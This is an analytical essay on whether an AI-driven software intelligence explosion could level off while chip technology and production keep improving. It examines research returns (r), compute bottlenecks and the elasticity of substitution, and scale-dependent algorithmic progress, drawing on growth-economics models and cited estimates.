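# Could a software-only intelligence explosion level off while hardware feedback loops continue?

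## What feeds back into AI progress, and what counts as a plateau?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, the improved systems do that work better, and progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compressing years of advances into months or less. In the software-only version, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods for existing chips. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen and how far it could go before levelling off. They have written much less about what AI-driven improvements in hardware would do afterwards.

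In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that this process has to repeat, which Good left implicit. Each system must build a successor that is better than itself at AI research.

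Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute the word "unquestionably". In their economic models, progress can slow down even if AI takes over all of AI research, either because improvements get harder to find or because the research runs short of something that smarter AI does not supply. Good's passage also does not distinguish between designing a better program and designing a better computer, which matters a great deal for the question of a plateau.

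### Three loops, three explosions

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill separate three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought.

In the software feedback loop, AI improves everything in AI development except the chips. That covers training algorithms, training data, adjustments to a model after its main training run, and how a finished model uses computing power while working on a problem. The central case is an AI laboratory where AI systems do all the research and engineering.

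The chip technology feedback loop depends on the research and design work that improves chips. People at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits) do that work today. If AI did it instead, the same number of factories would produce better chips, those chips would yield better AI, and that AI would improve the next chips.

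The chip production feedback loop increases the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and operate the factories. The extra chips train and run more AI, which designs better robots, and those robots build more factories.

"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" predicts that the earlier feedback loops will still be running when the later ones start, so it distinguishes three explosions by the loops they need. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. In an AI-technology intelligence explosion, software gains alone are too weak to sustain acceleration, but software and chip technology together are strong enough. A full-stack intelligence explosion needs chip production as well. The other two explosions therefore remain possible even if a software explosion fails or runs out.

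The division into three loops is a choice, as its authors concede. Fine-tuning a model and training a new one could count as separate loops, as could designing a chip and inventing a new chipmaking machine. Chan and colleagues use only two categories, software and hardware, and include both the quality and the quantity of chips in hardware. The finer division is more useful here because existing factories can produce better chips, while producing many more chips requires new factories.

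### Effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. The loops can be compared by how much they increase effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Suppose a laboratory increases its number of chips tenfold, and its researchers find methods that need only a tenth of the computation for the same result. The laboratory can now do what would have taken 100 times its original chips with the old methods. Its effective compute has grown by two orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, with one from the chips and one from the software.

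Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that put the growth of chips at about 3.3-fold a year and the growth of software efficiency in pretraining, the main training run of a language model, at about threefold. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold a year, which is also the figure for effective compute that Forethought takes from the research institute Epoch AI. The software figure is less certain, and estimates that include the later stages of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

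The same multiplication shows how better software can feed back into AI progress without new chips. Once AI systems can do research, Ord notes, the amount of AI labour is the compute available for it times the efficiency of the AI. A laboratory that halves the compute each automated researcher needs can run twice as many on the hardware it already has.

The measure is rougher than it looks, for two reasons. First, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) separates efficiency improvements, where a system does the same job with less computation, from capability improvements, where a system does something that earlier ones could not. Capability improvements have probably mattered more for the usefulness of AI, and they are much harder to express as a multiple. Second, the two factors are not fully independent. Chan and colleagues give the example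 of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute and fairly small ones at low levels. Recent software progress might therefore have been slower if the stock of chips had been fixed.

### Time lags and the order of automation

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one full round its generation time. In the software loop, most of this time goes to training. Forethought estimates that training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, and Chan and colleagues say that runs can now take three months or more. Improvements to an already trained model can arrive much sooner, some within days. In the chip technology loop, manufacturers need months to fit new technology into their factories, then many more months to print a useful stock of chips. Building a new chip factory takes years.

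These are typical figures, and each loop has faster and slower parts. For example, a factory can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but a better ASML machine helps only after someone has built it and installed it on the production line.

Suppose AI took over software research and chip research on the same day. If a round of software improvement took three months and better chips took, say, a year to come into service, the software loop would complete four rounds by the time the chip loop completed one. So a software explosion, if one is possible, would come before the others even if automation reached every field at once. The lags could shrink as AI finds quicker ways to train models or build factories, though Ord thinks they are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

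Automation will probably not reach every field at once either. Software research happens entirely on computers. AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it and observe their own workflows directly, and the short lag gives them a reason to start there. Chan and colleagues add that software research has many clear measures of success. Chip research is harder to automate on all of these counts. According to Forethought, its tasks are more varied, its specialists work outside the AI companies and pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI.

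Events since then fit the first step of this sequence. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) examined the question in March 2025, when humans did almost all the cognitive work of improving AI. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues had reported that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. But writing code is only part of research, and people still direct the work.

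A feedback loop with a long lag can also be strong. Davidson and colleagues consider chip production, the slowest of the three loops, the most likely to sustain acceleration once AI and robots run it. A software slowdown therefore need not end the acceleration of AI progress.

### Three things that "plateau" can mean

In the loosest sense, a plateau is a marked slowdown in software progress after a fast phase. It could have at least three causes.

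The returns to research may fade, with each improvement taking more work to find than the last and the AI workforce growing too slowly to compensate. If a software loop's first doubling of efficiency takes three months and each later doubling takes a third longer than the one before, the fifth takes over nine months and the tenth more than three years. The doublings still continue, and after the tenth the software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern "fizzling out", which is a little misleading, since in their equations technology keeps rising without limit while its growth rate falls. Whether software returns are this weak depends on a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress can also jump before it slows in this way, because automating the research speeds it up at first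 even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating.

AI research may run short of an input. It needs compute for experiments, data for training and, as long as AI cannot do every task, people. If these inputs cannot easily replace one another, the scarcest one limits the rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a system's total compute use is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If each process initially uses half the compute, AI can cut one process's use almost to zero and the total will still fall by only about half. Progress is fast at first, then stalls until the other process improves.

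Or there may be a ceiling beyond which no better software exists. For example, if kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, run at 50% efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues suppose for illustration, research can at most double their efficiency. This doesn't show that software as a whole is near such a limit, and other methods have improved by orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues use "plateau" only in this sense, to mean how far AI can improve before it meets effective physical limits, and they treat accelerating growth as always part of an S-shaped curve. Ord points out that growth towards a ceiling can look explosive until it gets close.

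All three causes would look much the same at first from inside an AI company, because the company would see only that doublings were taking longer. It could tell them apart by adding chips. If experiments had stalled for lack of compute, doubling the number of chips would immediately double effective compute and also restart software progress, so effective compute would eventually more than double. If software had reached a ceiling, doubling the chips would double effective compute but would not improve software. If returns were fading, the new chips would speed up software progress by running more automated researchers and experiments, but the next doubling of efficiency would still take more research than the last.

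New chips, then, can end a plateau caused by a shortage of compute, but they cannot raise a limit on how far software can improve. They also might not help if the missing input is human judgement, or data that somebody must gather in the physical world.

### Hardware that grows without feedback

The stock of chips would keep growing after a software plateau whether or not AI helped make them. Eth and Davidson say compute ordinarily grows because developers spend more money on it and hardware researchers get more computing power out of each dollar. Human effort and investment account for nearly all of this growth today. If software efficiency stopped improving but the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, effective compute would still rise about elevenfold in two years. AI would keep improving, and this could be mistaken for the effect of hardware feedback loops even if AI had designed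 none of the chips and built none of the factories.

Fast growth by itself is therefore poor evidence of feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the formal point that more compute, spending or researchers can speed up progress without changing whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues likewise define acceleration as self-sustaining only if it occurs without any growth in inputs from outside the loop.

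Reinvested revenue is an in-between case. Companies spend what they earn from AI products on more chips, which help to train better products. Cunningham and colleagues count this as a feedback loop and consider it clearly under way at individual firms. It is feedback, but it works through money while people still design and make the chips, and it can operate for years before AI contributes anything to semiconductor research or factory construction. It is therefore part of the baseline, and the two hardware loops would have to show an effect beyond it. Shortages of electricity or capital could slow that baseline growth.

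Analysts of the software explosion usually hold the stock of chips constant to isolate what software can do alone. Eth and Davidson say they make this assumption for the sake of analysis and that real hardware would probably keep improving. Once hardware can improve too, the full question has two parts. Suppose AI takes over AI research and software improves very fast for a time on roughly the chips that exist at that moment. Could that phase level off, for any of the three reasons above, while AI-driven gains in chip technology and chip production continued? If so, would those gains be strong enough to make progress accelerate again, beyond what human effort and investment would have delivered anyway?

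## Are the returns to software research high enough to sustain acceleration?

Once AI systems do all the research on AI software, progress accelerates only if the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Most attempts to estimate this balance use the same equation from growth economics.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. In the version that Chan and colleagues apply to AI software, it reads

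dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same workforce's rate of progress halves each time software quality doubles.

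While people do the research, E grows because companies and universities hire more of them. Suppose the workforce and the software both grow at steady rates. Then E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, since otherwise the growth rate of A would change. In other words, λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, and so

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

Researchers can therefore estimate r, the returns to research effort, from historical data. For example, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, so productivity rose by about a fifth, on average, for each doubling of research effort. They recommend this method only for rough estimates.

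Full automation makes the workforce depend on the software, because the number of automated researchers that fit on the same chips rises with the efficiency of the AI. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. The growth rate falls if λ is smaller. Growth therefore accelerates only if r exceeds 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals.

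From here on, r always means λ/β. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent of A in dA/dt when labour is proportional to A, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

### An accelerating case and a slowing case

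In an example, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. They assume the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, because recent estimates suggest that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training in about that time. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each takes 76% as long as the one before.

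Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The ninth doubling takes only about 16 days, far less than the three months that a major training run can take now. Under the equation, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the following two months, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

If λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, then r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. If the first again takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about nine years, and the ninth alone takes about two. This is a plateau in the sense of fading returns, but software quality never reaches a ceiling. In this example, it eventually grows slightly faster than the cube of the elapsed time.

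An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration in this model, but software could still improve very quickly for a few years. Both examples start from today's pace. If full automation immediately tripled that pace, every time would be a third as long, and the slowing case would take about three years to improve software 512-fold.

### Estimates from past research

Erdil and colleagues studied several kinds of software for which they could compare progress with research effort. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used its rising playing strength between 2013 and 2024 to estimate how much less computation it needed to play at a given level, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. They then looked for the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely, using a model that allows for sudden jumps such as the one in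 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks.

Davidson and colleagues quote r values from this line of work of 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation technique), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. The values fall on both sides of 1, and the chess value, which has the best record of progress behind it, is below 1. But chess programs and logic solvers are only loosely comparable to the AI systems that would do AI research.

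In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI look at AI research more directly, estimating r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measure output by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen, and research input by the number of papers in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. Chan and colleagues, who rely on these results, describe the input as the number of unique authors.

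Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a year-by-year record, so they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it with the data. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, whose lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so these data alone are not enough to tell whether r is above 1 in those fields.

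Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. They weight compute and staff by their shares of research spending. In 2024, OpenAI budgeted $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. A broader calculation, which includes stock given to staff and excludes people who don't do research, puts it at about 75%, and they settle on two thirds. If doubling both inputs doubles the total research input, these figures give an r of about 0.96.

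So the count of papers gives a value comfortably above 1 for language models, and the company data give a value just below it.

Another widely used estimate of r depends more on judgement. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) started from data on efficiency, then raised the estimate because software research also produces new capabilities and lowered it for obstacles such as limited compute for experiments. They arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues conclude that r is around 1 and possibly slightly higher. They estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

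These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Davidson and Houlden have already made a deduction for limited compute and Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 does not include one. Automation multiplies research labour but doesn't add chips, so part of the research input stops growing. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1. The two sides disagree more about the size of this deduction, and about how much to raise the estimates to account for new capabilities, than about the historical figures.

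### Can λ be above 1?

Chan and colleagues' accelerating example has a λ of 1.40, which, taken literally, means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. But in Jones's theory λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge in a note that exponents above 1 are unrealistic.

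The likely explanation is statistical. When research input and technology both grow steadily, their relative growth rates give r but very little information about λ and β separately. A high λ with a high β fits such a history about as well as a low λ with a low β.

Erdil and colleagues found that US research input and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data contain only about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent observations. They estimate λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The ratio of λ to β is about 0.25, with a standard error of only about 0.06 once they exclude negative values of λ, which would mean that extra research slows progress. They couldn't statistically rule out a λ of zero, at which the measured research input would have no effect on productivity.

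Separating the exponents is even harder for AI, because Ho and Whitfill have only one growth rate per field. The difference between 1.40 and 1.01 probably reflects their starting assumptions more than the data.

This affects how dramatic the acceleration would be, though it doesn't make r wrong. The time between doublings depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary widely for the same r. The table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and lowers λ to values the theory allows.

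| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | about 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | about 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 87% | about 32 months | over 100,000-fold |

Progress still accelerates in every row. But with a λ of 0.7, reaching a tenfold pace takes almost twice as long as in the published example, and software must have room to improve by more than five orders of magnitude. If it had room for only three, software would reach its limit long before progress became ten times as fast. The 17-month timetable needs an exponent that its own sources consider unrealistic, although Ho and Whitfill's ratio may well be sound.

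### Reasons why r could be lower

The historical estimates come from a time when AI companies were buying far more chips each year. Chan and colleagues note that some of the software gains may have depended on those extra chips, which would make the estimates too high for a period when the stock of chips barely grows.

The OpenAI figures show roughly how large this error can be. Dividing software progress by staff growth alone gives an r of about 1.3, but including compute as an input lowers it to 0.96. Leaving out compute can therefore change the conclusion about whether returns are high enough to sustain acceleration.

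Software may also have improved more slowly than is usually estimated. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a quickly written post by a self-described non-expert, disputes that the training efficiency of large language models has improved exponentially. It credits better learning algorithms with the transformer and perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018. A tenfold gain over seven years is about one doubling every two years. If only those gains counted, the OpenAI calculation would give an r of about 0.3. That is an extreme reading, because software research also improves data and many other parts of AI development.

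Another problem is that economists have tested the equation mainly on inputs and technologies that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automated AI research could increase the workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at the same time, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and people or AI systems have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of the software limits the progress that extra researchers can add at any moment. Ho and Whitfill consider this more realistic but harder to estimate.

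### Reasons why r could be higher

Most estimates cover only a model's main training run and leave out improvements developers make afterwards, such as fine-tuning the model or giving it tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance on particular tasks by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as about a hundredfold increase would. Adding these gains to the growth of A without a matching increase in measured research effort would raise r.

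Estimates of r depend heavily on how fast software is assumed to improve. Eth and Davidson start from two estimates: the training efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, and the cost of running models of equal performance halves every 3.6 months. They think the first is too cautious because it leaves out later improvements to a trained model, and the second too generous because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on about six months and argue that research effort has probably grown more slowly than that, which would put r above 1. The OpenAI calculation uses a doubling time of about 7.6 months and gives an r of 0.96. Using Chan and colleagues' 4.5 months, with the other inputs unchanged, would raise r to about 1.6.

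The measures of research effort could also be too narrow. Data from one company leave out the university research that the company draws on, and Ho and Whitfill think the number of researchers and the amount of compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If so, total research input has doubled fewer times than the company data suggest, and each doubling has produced more progress.

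The count of papers has a similar weakness, although it could bias the estimate of r in either direction. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network. Computer vision research contributed heavily to that idea, but a count of papers on language processing leaves that work out. Counting all of computer vision would add much research unrelated to language models. Leaving research out affects the estimate of r only if that research grew faster or slower than the research in the count.

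### What does A measure?

If A measures how efficiently a finished AI system runs, better software translates directly into a larger workforce, and E = kA holds exactly. However, the existing estimates for AI mostly use training efficiency, measured by the compute needed to produce a system of a given ability. Better training efficiency lets a laboratory train a more capable system with the same chips, but it doesn't directly give the laboratory more researchers.

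To use training efficiency in the equation, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling it is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. Nobody knows whether the returns to research effort are similar for training and for running AI systems.

Davidson and colleagues avoid the mismatch by counting software as "doubled" whenever an improvement helps AI research as much as doubling the efficiency of running the systems would. This definition puts efficiency and capability on one scale and makes research labour automatically proportional to A. But past progress is still hard to measure this way, because there is no record of how many extra researchers each model generation's new abilities were worth.

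The answer could change r a lot. Ord points out that a model based on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of equally able AI workers grows. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that helped more. Similarly, Chan and colleagues argue that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. In that case, more capable systems would increase effective labour by more than the equation assumes.

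Ho and Whitfill also see an effect in the other direction. If A measures intelligence, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and slower growth of A for the same research effort means a lower r. Anyone who measures intelligence instead of counting workers has to account for both the more valuable output per step and the smaller number of steps in the historical record. Researchers have very little data on either.

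### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on the existing data would add little, and they propose controlled experiments. One set would examine how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Published studies mix the two because each new model changes both, but researchers could change one while keeping the other fixed. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems might produce and filter better data themselves.

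Another experiment would randomly assign compute budgets of different sizes to research teams and compare how much each team improved the software. Random assignment matters because, in existing data, the best-funded laboratories may also have the best researchers. The results would help to show how far labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applied two versions of the same model to company data and reached opposite conclusions on this question.

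They also suggest testing algorithms that work well in small training runs in large ones. If the gains carry over reliably, automated researchers could do much of their work with small experiments. The final test would need as much compute as a leading company uses to train its best model, so very few organisations could run it. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question, partly because researchers would still have to interpret the results with models that may be wrong.

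AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues say that a better estimate of r requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that do research. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to the government and to outside auditors.

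## Could a shortage of compute, data or human work stop software progress?

AI research is largely experimental. Testing an idea for a better training method usually means training a model with it, which takes chips. In a software explosion, automation could multiply the number of researchers by a thousand while the chips for their experiments stayed the same. Data and human work could run short too. The better extra AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of any of these, the less that limit would hold back progress.

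### Compute and cognitive labour

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it reads

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is cognitive labour from people and AI systems, and γ is the weight of compute. F is research effort, which replaces E in the growth equation. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any lack of compute. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits research effort however much the other grows.

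Suppose K and L start at 1 with equal weights, so F is also 1, and L then grows without limit while K stays fixed. For any σ below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Research can therefore speed up by at most 2 times if σ is 0.5, and by at most 32 times if σ is 0.83. Tom Davidson works out these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table applies the same formula to smaller increases in labour.

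| σ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The value of 0.7 comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, which sceptics at Epoch AI have used as a guide. With ten times the labour, the values in the rows are still fairly close, so a modest early speed-up would be weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

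The ceilings also depend on the weights. Ho and Whitfill settled on two thirds as compute's share of OpenAI's research spending. If compute has that weight, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 at a σ of 0.5, and from 32 to about 8 at a σ of 0.83. If its weight is one third, the ceilings rise to 3 and 243. Duplicated work would lower all of these figures, because the pace of progress depends on F^λ. With a λ of 0.7, a 32-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress only 11-fold.

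A ceiling on speed eventually becomes a plateau, because ideas keep getting harder to find after research effort stops growing, and progress slows from its maximum. Whitfill and Wu derive the exact conditions for software progress to keep accelerating on fixed compute. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so r must be above 3 if compute's weight is two thirds. If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough unless β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

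### Estimating σ from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do. Under this assumption, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by measuring the size of this response in the data.

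Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and compute prices came from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Wages came from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. Data on research compute were the weakest. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

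The baseline model assumes that the compute needed for research doesn't depend on the size of the company's best models. Its estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean labour could easily replace compute. The second model assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest training run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with them.

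The two models give different results because they price compute differently. Over the decade, companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. The baseline model uses the price of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the shift counts as a switch to the cheaper input. The other model uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so fast. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with more staff.

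Neither result is secure. Most of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks leave σ well above 1 in the baseline model, but calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89, about one standard error below 1. They call this qualitatively similar, although 1 is the threshold that matters. The second model has a more basic problem, which is that research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied a lot. In the second model's favour, adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline model were correct.

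In the second model, more efficient algorithms don't relieve the shortage of compute, because useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the company's main training run. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of that run, and research gets a third as much compute as the run. The company can then do about 33 experiments. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, it can repeat any of them with a tenth of the compute. But its next flagship model, trained on the same chips, has ten times the effective compute of the last one, so an experiment at 1% of that scale is also ten times as large. The company can still do only about 33 experiments.

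An AI lab could run more experiments by moving chips away from its main training run, though this would make its flagship model weaker. Or its researchers could learn to draw conclusions from experiments at 0.1% of the frontier scale, and later at 0.01%. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments does not affect whether an explosion is possible. But if automated researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

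### Can researchers make do with small experiments?

Davidson thinks a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop software progress. In Forethought's essay, he argues that near-frontier experiments may be unnecessary, because researchers might extrapolate from runs that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute. With abundant labour, they could also design each experiment more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the system more efficient. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that more research could plausibly improve this. They also note that small experiments may reveal little about what works as frontier models get larger, and they call the evidence on compute mixed.

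Davidson also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, he reasons, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

His other arguments concern economists' estimates of σ from elsewhere, which imply maximum speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.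 Eight guesses are weak evidence, but their median of six times is incompatible with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, where even unlimited labour only doubles the pace.

Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because businesses take time to reorganise production around an input that has become plentiful. Automated researchers might be able to reorganise their work in days or weeks. There may also be several routes to better AI, some of which need few large experiments, and researchers could concentrate on the one that compute limits least.

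Davidson concludes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If so, a shortage of compute would have little effect while AI multiplied research labour by ten to a thousand, but a large effect after about five orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. His range for σ depends heavily on his view that a maximum speed-up below 10 times is implausible, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower maximum.

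### Gains that appear only at large scale

The argument from history assumes that steady measured progress reflects a steady flow of new discoveries. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of that progress may instead have come from using a few old discoveries at larger scales. They tried to identify which innovations had produced the roughly 22,000-fold rise in language models' training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

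They first trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, such as the optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters during training. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older type of network) to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

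They then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how the difference changed with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, contributes a further factor of 3.7. The innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contribute a factor of only 2.6.

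The gains multiply to about 3,360 times, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total, measured in orders of magnitude. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period could be only about 20 times.

So measured efficiency can keep rising without new discoveries, as long as training runs get bigger. That weakens Davidson's argument from history, because a shortage of near-frontier experiments could have slowed discovery without showing up in the measured trend. The trend is also a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips, where the transformer would keep its advantage at today's scale but that advantage would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

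The researchers also point out that an innovation whose advantage grows with scale can look modest in a small test, so a company might overlook it without large experiments. But their own results give some support to the view that small experiments can be enough. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing models of several sizes, all tiny by current standards. However, they knew what to look for, and automated researchers testing thousands of new designs would not.

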